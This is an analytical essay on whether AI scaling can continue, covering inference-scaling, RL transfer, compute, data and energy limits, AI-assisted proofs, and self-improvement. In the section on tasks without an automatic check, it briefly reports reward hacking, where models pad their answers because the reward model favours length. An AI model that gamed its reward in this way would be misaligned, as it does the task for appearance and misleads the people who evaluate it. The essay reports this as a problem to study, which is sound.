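*Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published by the philosopher Toby Ord in October 2025, examines how much of the improvement from reasoning models came from better reasoning and how much from longer reasoning. Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet that he assumed was its starting point. He drew a line through the newer model's scores at different answer lengths and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at the older model's answer length. He attributed this gap to reinforcement learning and the rest of the gain to longer answers.

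| Benchmark | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer answers (points) | Share from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition mathematics) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The shares depend on the reasoning length at which one compares the models. RL taught the newer model to use long reasoning, and the older model might have gained little from 30 times as many tokens. If Ord had compared the two at the longer length, RL would have received most of the credit. The data also cover only one pair of models. His choice is still right for assessing cost, because someone must pay for the tokens regardless of what made them useful.

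A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users, but it pays for inference at every use. Suppose a short answer costs one cent and a reasoned answer costs 30 cents. A billion answers would then cost $300 million instead of $10 million, and the bill would double if demand doubled. Ord's figures for the MATH benchmark imply a ratio of about 30 to 1.

Ord also argued that RL scales poorly. As Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) recounts, he read from the o1 charts that 100 times the inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times the RL compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, RL would need roughly 10,000 times the compute to raise accuracy from 20% to 80%. Epoch AI considers this weak evidence because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axes. It also notes that the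 best recipe in the study by Khatri and colleagues improved more than twice as steeply as an older one.

Epoch AI's more important reply is that the price of a fixed level of ability falls quickly, by an estimated five- to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Because GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, the cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Falling prices help people who can wait, but anyone who wants the newest ability as soon as it appears still pays full price. Epoch AI adds that benchmarks may exaggerate the decline, because small models that imitate larger ones do disproportionately well on them.

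Longer tasks also use more compute simply because they involve more work. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring AI's cost as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. If a job ten times as large costs ten times as much for both AI and a person, AI has not become less competitive. Ord's worry applies when that fraction rises.

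### Agents that work for half a day

In July 2026 the S-shaped curve appeared again, this time without any training. *EdgeBench* (2026), from the Seed research team at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, gave AI agents 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific data analysis, formal proofs and games. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task. Each of five models had three 12-hour runs at every task, and some longer runs brought the total to about 38,000 hours. The agents could test their work, submit versions to a judge with hidden tests, and revise. ByteDance calls this learning from the environment, but the models' parameters stayed fixed. All the improvement came from notes, files and feedback the agents accumulated, which makes this a form of inference scaling.

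Averaged over all tasks, an agent's best score so far followed

S = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β),

where t is time spent, S_max the ceiling and t_mid the time needed to reach half of it. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.998 (1 would be exact), and a curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest to within about a point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 39.0 points after two hours, 45.7 after four and 51.3 after twelve.

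The precision is less remarkable than it looks. A best-so-far score can't fall, and an average of 134 such scores is bound to be smooth, even though single tasks showed long plateaus and sudden jumps. Three other S-shaped formulas fitted almost equally well. A comparison on 17 of the tasks is more informative. Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 when it worked for 12 hours without a break, and 36.1 when it made six fresh two-hour attempts and kept the best. The agent was therefore building on what it had found out, not just benefiting from more chances at a good result.

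*EdgeBench* also reports that learning speed doubles about every three months across successive models, measured by how many points they gain in two hours on 18 tasks where they start from similar scores. Like METR's time horizons, this is a trend over time and not a scaling law. *China's ByteDance discovers new scaling law that could sustain AI boom* (Chen, 2026) presented the doubling as something agents achieve by working in real environments for long periods, but each agent's progress slows during a run.

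### Tasks without an automatic check

Amodei responds to doubts about RL by arguing that it is at the stage pretraining was at between GPT-1 and GPT-2. He told Patel that Anthropic sees gains proportional to the logarithm of the amount of training on a wide variety of tasks, not only mathematics contests. Developers began with those contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other kinds of work. He expects this breadth to produce general skill, as broad web text did, so he thinks developers don't need to build a practice environment for every piece of office software.

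Breadth is harder to get in RL, however, because web text supplies its own right answers, while an RL task needs a way to score each attempt. A program can compare a number with the known solution or run software against tests, but it can't judge a novel. Amodei therefore still had some doubt about tasks that can't be checked this way, since models might master all the checkable ones and carry over only part of that ability. He was almost sure that models would learn to do both, because he already saw substantial generalization from checkable tasks to others, but he gave Patel no measurements of it.

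Published experiments give this mixed support. When Cheng and colleagues trained two models from different families on the same mathematics problems, one model's scores on many other tasks rose while the other's fell. Adding coding problems to the training improved coding but did not help on every task. Amodei could fairly reply that training on only two subjects is still equivalent to the GPT-1 stage.

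*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) tests Amodei's claim more directly by separately varying the practice questions and the source of the reward. The reward came from either an automatic checker or a reward model, a network that learns from preference data to score answers. Training on ordinary chat requests with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a checker. But when the reward came from a checker, gains on open-ended tasks soon levelled off, regardless of the practice questions. Transfer was therefore weakest from checker-based training to open-ended tasks, the kind his claim depends on. Each run used only 20 to 27 GPU-hours, and the models did not reason at length, so the result may not hold for the largest systems.

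If it does hold, progress on uncheckable work will depend on the quality of the reward. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) notes that non-expert raters cannot certify expert writing, and that training hard against an imperfect reward encourages reward hacking, such as padding answers because the reward model scores longer ones higher. Developers can instead use rubrics, which list explicit criteria for judging an answer. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes work in which combining checkers for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone. Rubrics make judgements more consistent, but somebody still has to decide what counts as good work, such as a good novel.

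OpenAI's human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but did not prefer it on some writing and language tasks. In *The Scaling Sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord*, Ord concludes that benchmarks are now a weaker guide to unmeasured abilities than they were before reasoning models, because companies concentrate RL on abilities they care about and can check.

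### A looser hypothesis

The chess experiments are the best evidence that RL builds predictably on pretraining. Shen and colleagues trained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters and found that a lower pretraining loss predicted a higher puzzle score after any given amount of RL. Models that had seen more games in pretraining also improved faster during RL. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to use for RL rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A language model with a billion parameters, trained on mathematical text, also scored higher and improved faster during RL after longer pretraining. Pretraining loss therefore still matters, at least for tasks where answers can be checked reliably.

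The narrow hypothesis that GPT-3 made famous, that predicting the next token at ever larger scale would be enough, has fared worse. Developers got much more by adding a second objective, RL, which needs practice tasks and scoring methods that people must build. The steady gains support Amodei's broader version, which already included RL, but that version is much less exact than the scaling laws of 2020. It has to account for the breadth of the tasks, the quality of the rewards and the length of the answers as well as parameters, data and compute, and its performance ceilings change when developers change their methods. It supports a general expectation that more compute will keep helping, and fairly good forecasts within a single training run on mathematics, but it does not yet provide a formula for how much RL on checkable problems will improve work that nobody can check.

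## Whether scaling can continue and whether it is enough

Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. To keep up that pace, developers need more text, chips, electricity and money, and the supply of each grows at a different rate. Many researchers think developers could get enough of all four and still not reach AGI.

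### Text

Text is the hardest input to increase, because people write it slowly. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated the useful stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and the benefit of reusing text in training. They expected developers to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032.

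The rule of twenty tokens per parameter gives a similar date. By that rule, 300 trillion tokens suit a model with 15 trillion parameters, and training it takes

6 × (15 × 10¹²) × (300 × 10¹²) = 2.7 × 10²⁸ operations,

or 54 times as many as Grok 4. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will reach that level around the start of 2028. RL delays the date a little, since it takes part of the compute and needs practice problems instead of web text. But developers often train small models on far more than twenty tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run, which brings the date forward. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* considers text plausibly short already for training with 2026 compute, and likely to be very short by 2028 to 2030.

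By the corrected Chinchilla formula, the model with 15 trillion parameters would be only about 0.02 nats above the floor, while Chinchilla was 0.16 above it. The formula is unreliable that far outside the data used to fit it. If it did hold, web text would run out at about the point where more of it would do little to improve average prediction, though rare and valuable abilities could still depend on the last hundredth of a nat.

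Developers can also train on images, audio and video, or on synthetic data, which is generated by models. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a projection from September 2025, argues that these sources can overcome the shortage of data. Synthetic data works best in mathematics and programming, where software can filter out mistakes. Without such a filter, it can harm the models trained on it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on the output of earlier models lost the rarer patterns of the original text.

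### Chips and electricity

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further, but the evidence is not statistically significant, and the figures did not yet include sales of Nvidia's newest chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the bottlenecks in 2025 were memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins a processor to its memory, rather than the processors themselves.

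Training compute has grown about twice as fast as the supply of chips. Developers can keep this up for a while by training for longer. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* finds that training runs are getting about 40% longer each year and could last a year by around 2029. Runs much longer than that make little sense, because a developer who started later, with better chips and methods, could finish sooner.

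The leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of all AI compute in 2025, and that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year. If all three grew at that rate while the total grew 2.5-fold a year, their combined share would rise from 25% to 100% in about three years. But they need many of those chips to serve customers. In *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Epoch AI found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

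Electricity limits how many chips a company can run in one place. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the site Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 is second at 946 megawatts, though Epoch AI's *AI data centers* ranks it first by computing capacity. About one in five power estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4, so the power ranking could be wrong.

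The power capacity of the largest AI data centre site has doubled about every ten months since mid-2024. The largest project that Epoch AI tracks, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in the second quarter of 2028, which would slow the doubling time to about 16 months from now. But Epoch AI lists a site only after construction has started, and companies can build one in under two years, so a larger one could still open by then. Local opposition may be a bigger obstacle than engineering. In November 2026, US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026).

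### Projections to 2030

*AI in 2030* projected that the largest models of 2030 would use about 1,000 times the compute of the largest models of 2025. A thousand times the compute of Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁹ operations. An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as the unit of comparison, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that. Training such a model in a year would therefore take about 40 million H100s. The New Carlisle data center has the equivalent of roughly 700,000.

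A thousandfold increase in training compute over five years requires about fourfold growth a year. If the world's computing capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, it will increase only about a hundredfold in that time. The remaining factor of ten would have to come from longer training runs, a larger share of the chips or less precise arithmetic. Missing the projection would slow progress but not end it. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a thousandfold increase in compute removes 71% of the reducible loss and a hundredfold increase removes 56%, provided training data grows enough to match.

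*Slowdown After 2028* predicts a sharper slowdown, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. At that rate, repeating the scale-up of the six years after ChatGPT's release would take another 20 to 25 years. Much of the growth so far has come from larger budgets, and once companies cannot raise them further, they will have to wait for chips to become cheaper. If the forecast is right, scaling will have only a few more years to produce general intelligence before large increases in compute take much longer.

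### Money

According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon plans about $220 billion in capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, these four biggest investors plan to spend about $740 billion, up from roughly $410 billion in 2025, though not all of it is for AI. Epoch AI puts the cost of Colossus 2, a single large site, at $58 billion once complete.

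Until recently these companies could pay for construction with the cash their businesses generated. In June, Epoch AI calculated that their capital spending, together with Oracle's, would overtake that cash in the third quarter of 2026. After that they must borrow, sell shares or use up savings, so they depend more on investors' confidence.

That confidence weakened in the autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, 2026). Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on the spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest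 day in a year*, 2026).

Some of the people doing the spending also worry about returns. Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, said in August that AI revenue could not yet support the investment and that the industry might hit an "air pocket", when the money has been spent but the income has not arrived (reported in Chinese by 鲍, *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*). But revenue is growing very fast. OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026 (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI's most important number*), and Anthropic's more than tripled in the first quarter alone. *AI in 2030* assumed that revenue would triple every year, and so far it has.

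A crash in AI investment would probably delay scaling rather than end it. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* projects that models in 2031 will have 200 to 400 times the compute of those now in use, and guesses that a burst bubble might reduce this by up to a factor of three. That would be a delay of about one year at the projected rate of growth. The effect could be larger, since companies that had just lost heavily might never return to their old rate of spending.

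### Sutton on learning from experience

Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* is a founding text for believers in scaling, but Sutton doubts that language models are a good example of its lesson. In *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end* (2025), an interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen. An animal acts, observes the result and corrects its expectations, whereas a model in pretraining takes no actions and learns only what somebody wrote next. Because it has no goal outside the text, it has no way to find out that an action was a mistake. It also stops learning when training ends, however often it then fails. Sutton therefore sees language models as another case of building in human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

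The first half of this argument applies much better to pretraining than to the systems of 2026. In RL, a model can write a program and be trained on whether it works, which is a fact about the world rather than about what somebody wrote. The second half is harder to answer, because a model's parameters normally stay fixed during use. Agents can keep notes, and in ByteDance's *EdgeBench* they did better in one 12-hour run than in six separate two-hour attempts. But an employee who could remember the job only through written notes would also improve, just less than one who learned it. Epoch AI also reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that results on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether models learn from experience, suggest that they struggle to do so.

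### Sutskever on the return of research

Ilya Sutskever helped build the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest, co-founded OpenAI, and now runs Safe Superintelligence. He told Patel in *Ilya Sutskever – We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* (November 2025) that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. Companies saw scaling as a low-risk investment because adding data and compute to a known recipe reliably produced a better model. But the data is finite, and Sutskever did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expected the next large advances to come from new ideas, tested on much bigger computers than researchers had before 2020.

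His main reason was that models generalize much worse than people do. He described one student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career. He thought RL makes models resemble the first, partly because companies choose training tasks with the benchmarks in mind. This would explain how a model can score so well on tests and still, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one, then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

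Sutskever has a commercial interest in this view, because his company has less compute than its rivals and is betting on new ideas. His programming example is also out of date, since agents have become much more reliable over the past year. But the broader complaint remains. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, including the two that led its index of benchmark results.

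### The gap in sample efficiency

Sample efficiency is how much a learner gains from each example. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) notes that children hear fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many, and newer models train on more. Children also learn from seeing, touching and acting, but children born blind still learn to speak well.

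Amodei's reply, that pretraining is partly like evolution, would explain why a model needs so much more text than a child. One problem is that evolution has to pass its results through the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or under 800 megabytes, while Chinchilla's parameters take up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (Zador, 2019) argues that a genome is too small to specify a brain's wiring connection by connection, and must instead contain general rules for growing it. If so, evolution gave people very little of the kind of knowledge that a model gets from text. It may have given them a better way to learn, which is what Sutton and Sutskever think the models lack.

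In a second reply, Amodei told Patel that a trained model learns quickly from its context, the text it is given, which can be a million tokens long. He placed this somewhere between people's short-term and long-term learning. He also recalled giving an early model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which amounted to a crude statistical regression. The model had never seen regression in that form.

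Models learn less efficiently from data than children do. How much this matters depends partly on whether developers can make more data, as they can for mathematics and code. It remains a disadvantage where examples are few, such as in a new scientific field or when learning the habits of a particular company. This inefficiency is also why text is in short supply, since a model that learned as efficiently as a child would not run out of it for a very long time.

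### Surveys and panels

Many researchers share these doubts. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's (AAAI) *2025 Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*, 76% of 475 respondents said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey measures opinion in early 2025, mostly among researchers at universities, and respondents may have interpreted "current approaches" differently. Someone who counted reinforcement learning on reasoning as a new approach could have answered "unlikely" and still expected AGI soon. Most researchers in the field had also underestimated scaling before GPT-3.

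Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its latest five-yearly assessment on 10 November 2026. Its 12-member panel, chaired by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, credits scaling with the main advances since 2021. According to Constantin, the panel concludes that new high-quality data is running short, that compute for the leading models costs too much, and that AI "is not yet paying its way". The panel expects progress to depend now on better algorithms, smaller models and letting models reason for longer, although longer reasoning is also a form of scaling. The panel's claims are mostly about cost, and they leave open what a developer with enough money could build.

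### The mathematical results of late 2026

The panel warned that its report would already be out of date when people read it. Ten days later, on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, 2026). The hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, and few researchers had expected such a result from a language model. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

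Four days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI published a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of making the best use of limited resources when all the constraints are linear. Unlike the known efficient methods, it doesn't need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem have more digits. Whether such an algorithm exists was one of the two big open problems in optimization, according to Sophie Huiberts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026). On 2 December, Anthropic released a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem for Hilbert spaces, which is whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that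 an internal Claude model found an operator with no such subspace and that proof checkers confirmed the argument.

These results refute a common argument that scaling is not enough because systems that learn from human text can only recombine what people already know. They also weaken any version of Sutskever's argument in which poor generalization would keep models from doing original work. Ordinary mathematicians have begun to use the models too. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged AI help in August 2026, up from 4% in April, though only 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution.

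The results are weaker evidence about general intelligence. Proofs are the easiest kind of work to check, so RL works best on them. Sutskever could say that the models, like his student with 10,000 hours of practice, have reached the top of the one subject they practised. Sutton could add that a model that is told whether each attempt succeeded is learning from experience, as he recommends. The Riemann proof also had a human contributor, Alpöge, who guided the approach until, in words that Mowshowitz quotes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

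These results also don't show how much of the improvement came from scale. Grok 4 used about 1,600 times as much training compute as GPT-3, but the methods had changed too. A clean test would be to train a model with GPT-3's methods and 2026 levels of compute, then see whether it can write proofs, but no company has a reason to pay for this.

### Algorithmic progress

Researchers measure improvements in method by how much less compute a new method needs to reach the same performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. If compute also grows fivefold in a year, the combined effect is about the same as using 14 times the compute with unchanged methods.

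Multiplying growth in compute by gains from better methods assumes that each method helps by the same factor at every scale, but some of the most important ones do not. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an estimate that better methods had raised efficiency 22,000-fold from 2012 to 2023. They tested the main innovations one by one in small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest came from replacing older networks with the transformer, whose advantage grows with compute.

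*Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates the effect with invented numbers. Suppose a sparse design is 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a run of 10²⁰ operations, and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A developer who adopts it while increasing compute 100,000-fold, from the smaller run to the larger, ends up with the equivalent of 400,000 times the old compute. Counting the new design first credits it with a factor of 1.1 and scale with the rest, while counting scale first credits the design with a factor of four. Both calculations are correct, and no measurement can decide between them, because part of the gain required both the new design and the larger scale.

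Neither scale nor new ideas alone explains the progress in AI, which is a problem for both sides of the debate over whether scaling is enough. Older networks would have gained much less from the same compute, and many of the ideas that improved on them would have looked worthless on a small computer.

The question has practical importance because of a possible feedback loop. If AI systems could do all the research on AI software, better software would mean more and better researchers, who would improve the software again. Whether this runs away or dies out depends on a quantity that Davidson calls r:

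r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research input.

If r is above 1, doubling the research input more than doubles software efficiency. Each round of improvement then comes faster than the last, even with a fixed stock of chips. If r is below 1, each round takes longer than the one before.

Past data may exaggerate r, since it comes from years when compute was growing quickly. Davidson imagines a company that trained a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But in a feedback loop with fixed compute, the company would have to use the new methods with only 10²⁵ operations. If the old methods would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match the resulting model, the true gain in efficiency is only 2.5-fold.

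Davidson considers the bias small because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, during which compute hardly grows. But when r is near the threshold, even a modest bias could change the answer. If research input also grew 2.5-fold in his example, r would be ln 3.3 / ln 2.5, or about 1.3, on the first calculation and exactly 1 on the second. His numbers are illustrative, and he asks the companies to publish the comparison because only they have the real ones.

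### AI systems that help with AI research

Google DeepMind has reported mixed evidence on how far AI has automated its own development. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) summarizes the findings of the company's October 2026 report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen steadily, with no significant acceleration. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and to investment in the organization.

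The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) that on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. Faisal (2026) explains in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that AI systems help researchers to design networks, tune settings, generate training data and find bugs. Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, but Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the self-improvement process runs without people.

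Both accounts can be true. AI can be a major factor in a steady rate of progress if that rate would otherwise have fallen, and a company can release models more often without improving them faster. Where the accounts conflict, the October report deserves more weight than the interview because it gives measurements.

Code is a poor measure of research. Amodei himself told Patel that AI writing 90% of a company's lines of code is "a very weak criterion". Suppose researchers spend half their time on code and AI makes that half eight times as fast. A project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 ≈ 0.56 of its original time, which makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the pace. Thomas Kwa of METR, discussing figures from Anthropic, similarly argues that much more code need not mean much faster research, though others at METR disagree with his conclusions. Epoch AI found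 that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was recently doubling about every month, but this doesn't measure what the researchers discover with them.

Outside checks are difficult. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and did not think the evidence supported the conclusion. METR criticized the sample size, coarse questions and framing of the survey on model use that Anthropic had relied on. It added that Anthropic had overlooked how much research could speed up before it is fully automated. METR's own assessment of Anthropic, from November, is also limited because it covers one company and depends on a subjective estimate, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as Globaia notes.

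The industry is now betting partly on self-improvement rather than on scale alone. 鲍 reports that Sekhon called self-improvement the core investment case for the spending, although he said that current systems were far from redesigning themselves. At the same meeting, researchers from DeepMind and OpenAI expected it in 2027 or 2028. If they are right, scaling could lead to AGI even if today's methods lack something essential, as Sutton and Sutskever believe, because scaled-up systems might find the missing method themselves. These systems would still have to test their ideas, and methods that help only at large scale need large experiments, so a shortage of chips would slow this research too.

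## The argument that more capable AI will bring large benefits

The main optimistic argument about scaling is that more capable AI will help people to cure diseases, make discoveries and produce more of what they need. It has four premises:

1. AI systems will keep becoming more capable.
2. Intelligence is a scarce input to medicine, science and economic growth, so more of it will improve all three.
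3. Societies can absorb the gains and share them.
4. The systems do what people intend.

The scaling hypothesis supports only the premise that AI will become more capable. A loss curve does not show how long a drug trial takes or who can afford the drug. The argument also assumes that medicine and science are short of intelligence, which has to be judged from how hospitals and laboratories work, and that societies can absorb the gains, which depends on firms, schools and governments. If either assumption is wrong, the benefits will be smaller or come later. If powerful systems do not do what people intend (the alignment problem), the result could be worse than not having them.

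### Altman on the value of intelligence

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, summarized the argument in *Three Observations* (2025). He wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year, and that the value of steadily increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". He therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

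The logarithm by itself is a reason to stop, since each further step in intelligence costs ten times as much as the one before. Altman's conclusion therefore depends on how fast value grows. Suppose that every tenfold increase in resources adds one unit of intelligence, and compare two ways in which value might respond:

| Resources | Intelligence | Value if every step triples it | Value if the steps multiply it by 3, 9, 27 and 81 |
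|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 2 | 9 | 27 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 81 | 59,049 |

If every step triples the value, which is ordinary exponential growth, the value per unit of resources falls from 1 to 0.008. If the multiplier also grows, the value per unit first falls to 0.27 and then rises to 5.9. An investor who stopped after two steps in the second case would have missed nearly all of the gain, while an investor in the first case should have stopped at once.

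Altman gives no measurements that would distinguish the two cases, and there is no agreed unit of intelligence. If the unit is the logarithm of resources, his first observation is true by definition, and the argument's only substantive claim is about how value grows with spending. The rapid growth in AI companies' revenue is some evidence for that claim. GPT-4.5 is evidence against it, at least as a rule for every step, because the model improved about as much as the scaling laws predicted but still lost out to cheaper models.

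Altman also imagines an AI agent that works like a fairly junior software engineer on tasks of up to a couple of days, and asks the reader to imagine a million of them in every field. He grants that such an agent would need a lot of human supervision. If each agent needed an hour of supervision a week, a million would need 25,000 full-time supervisors, so a firm with that many agents would soon be short of supervisors instead of engineers.

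### Amodei on the limits of intelligence

Shortages of this kind are the subject of the most careful version of the argument, which Amodei published in 2024 as *Machines of Loving Grace*. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots, and Amodei proposes to ask in the same way what else a task needs before more intelligence can help. He lists five limiting factors:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells and animals grow no faster for a clever experimenter, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
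- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a vastly better predictor could see only slightly further ahead.
- People impose constraints, through laws, habits and the requirements of clinical trials.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Given time, he expects intelligence to find ways around some of these, for example by developing cell experiments that replace slower ones on animals.

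His main forecast is that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He defines powerful AI as millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The forecast depends on something close to the sufficiency claim being true, and it gives little indication of what weaker systems would achieve.

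Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or changing living things, drives more than half of progress in biology. He thinks that more talent could increase the rate of these discoveries at least tenfold. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

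Both patterns have other explanations. A scientist with one famous discovery gets better students and more money, which makes a second discovery more likely, and an idea that looks overdue in hindsight may have been one of hundreds that looked equally promising. The step from better tools to faster progress in general is also large. If the major discoveries account for half of progress and AI speeds up only those tenfold, overall progress becomes 5.5 times as fast, so 5 to 10 years would bring about 28 to 55 years' worth. The full tenfold speedup depends on Amodei's further claim that most other progress in biology follows from these discoveries.

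Some of his examples require more than the century of progress he is compressing. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year and suggests that reductions of 95% or more are possible. At 2% a year, death rates would fall by 87% in a century, and a 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years. The forecast could still come true, but only if AI lowers death rates more than ten times as fast as the existing trend.

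### A worked bottleneck

Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, five in the laboratory and five in human trials. If AI makes the laboratory work ten times faster, that stage shrinks to half a year, but the trials still take five years. The whole process then takes 5.5 years, which is about 1.8 times faster.

In general, if AI speeds up a share p of the process by a factor s, the whole becomes faster by

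1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law.

| Share of the process that AI speeds up | Overall gain if that share is 10 times faster | Overall gain if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

AI can therefore produce a tenfold gain only if it speeds up nearly everything. This is why Amodei insists that he means more than a tool for analysing data. His "virtual biologist" would also design experiments, run them through robots or human assistants, and invent new methods.

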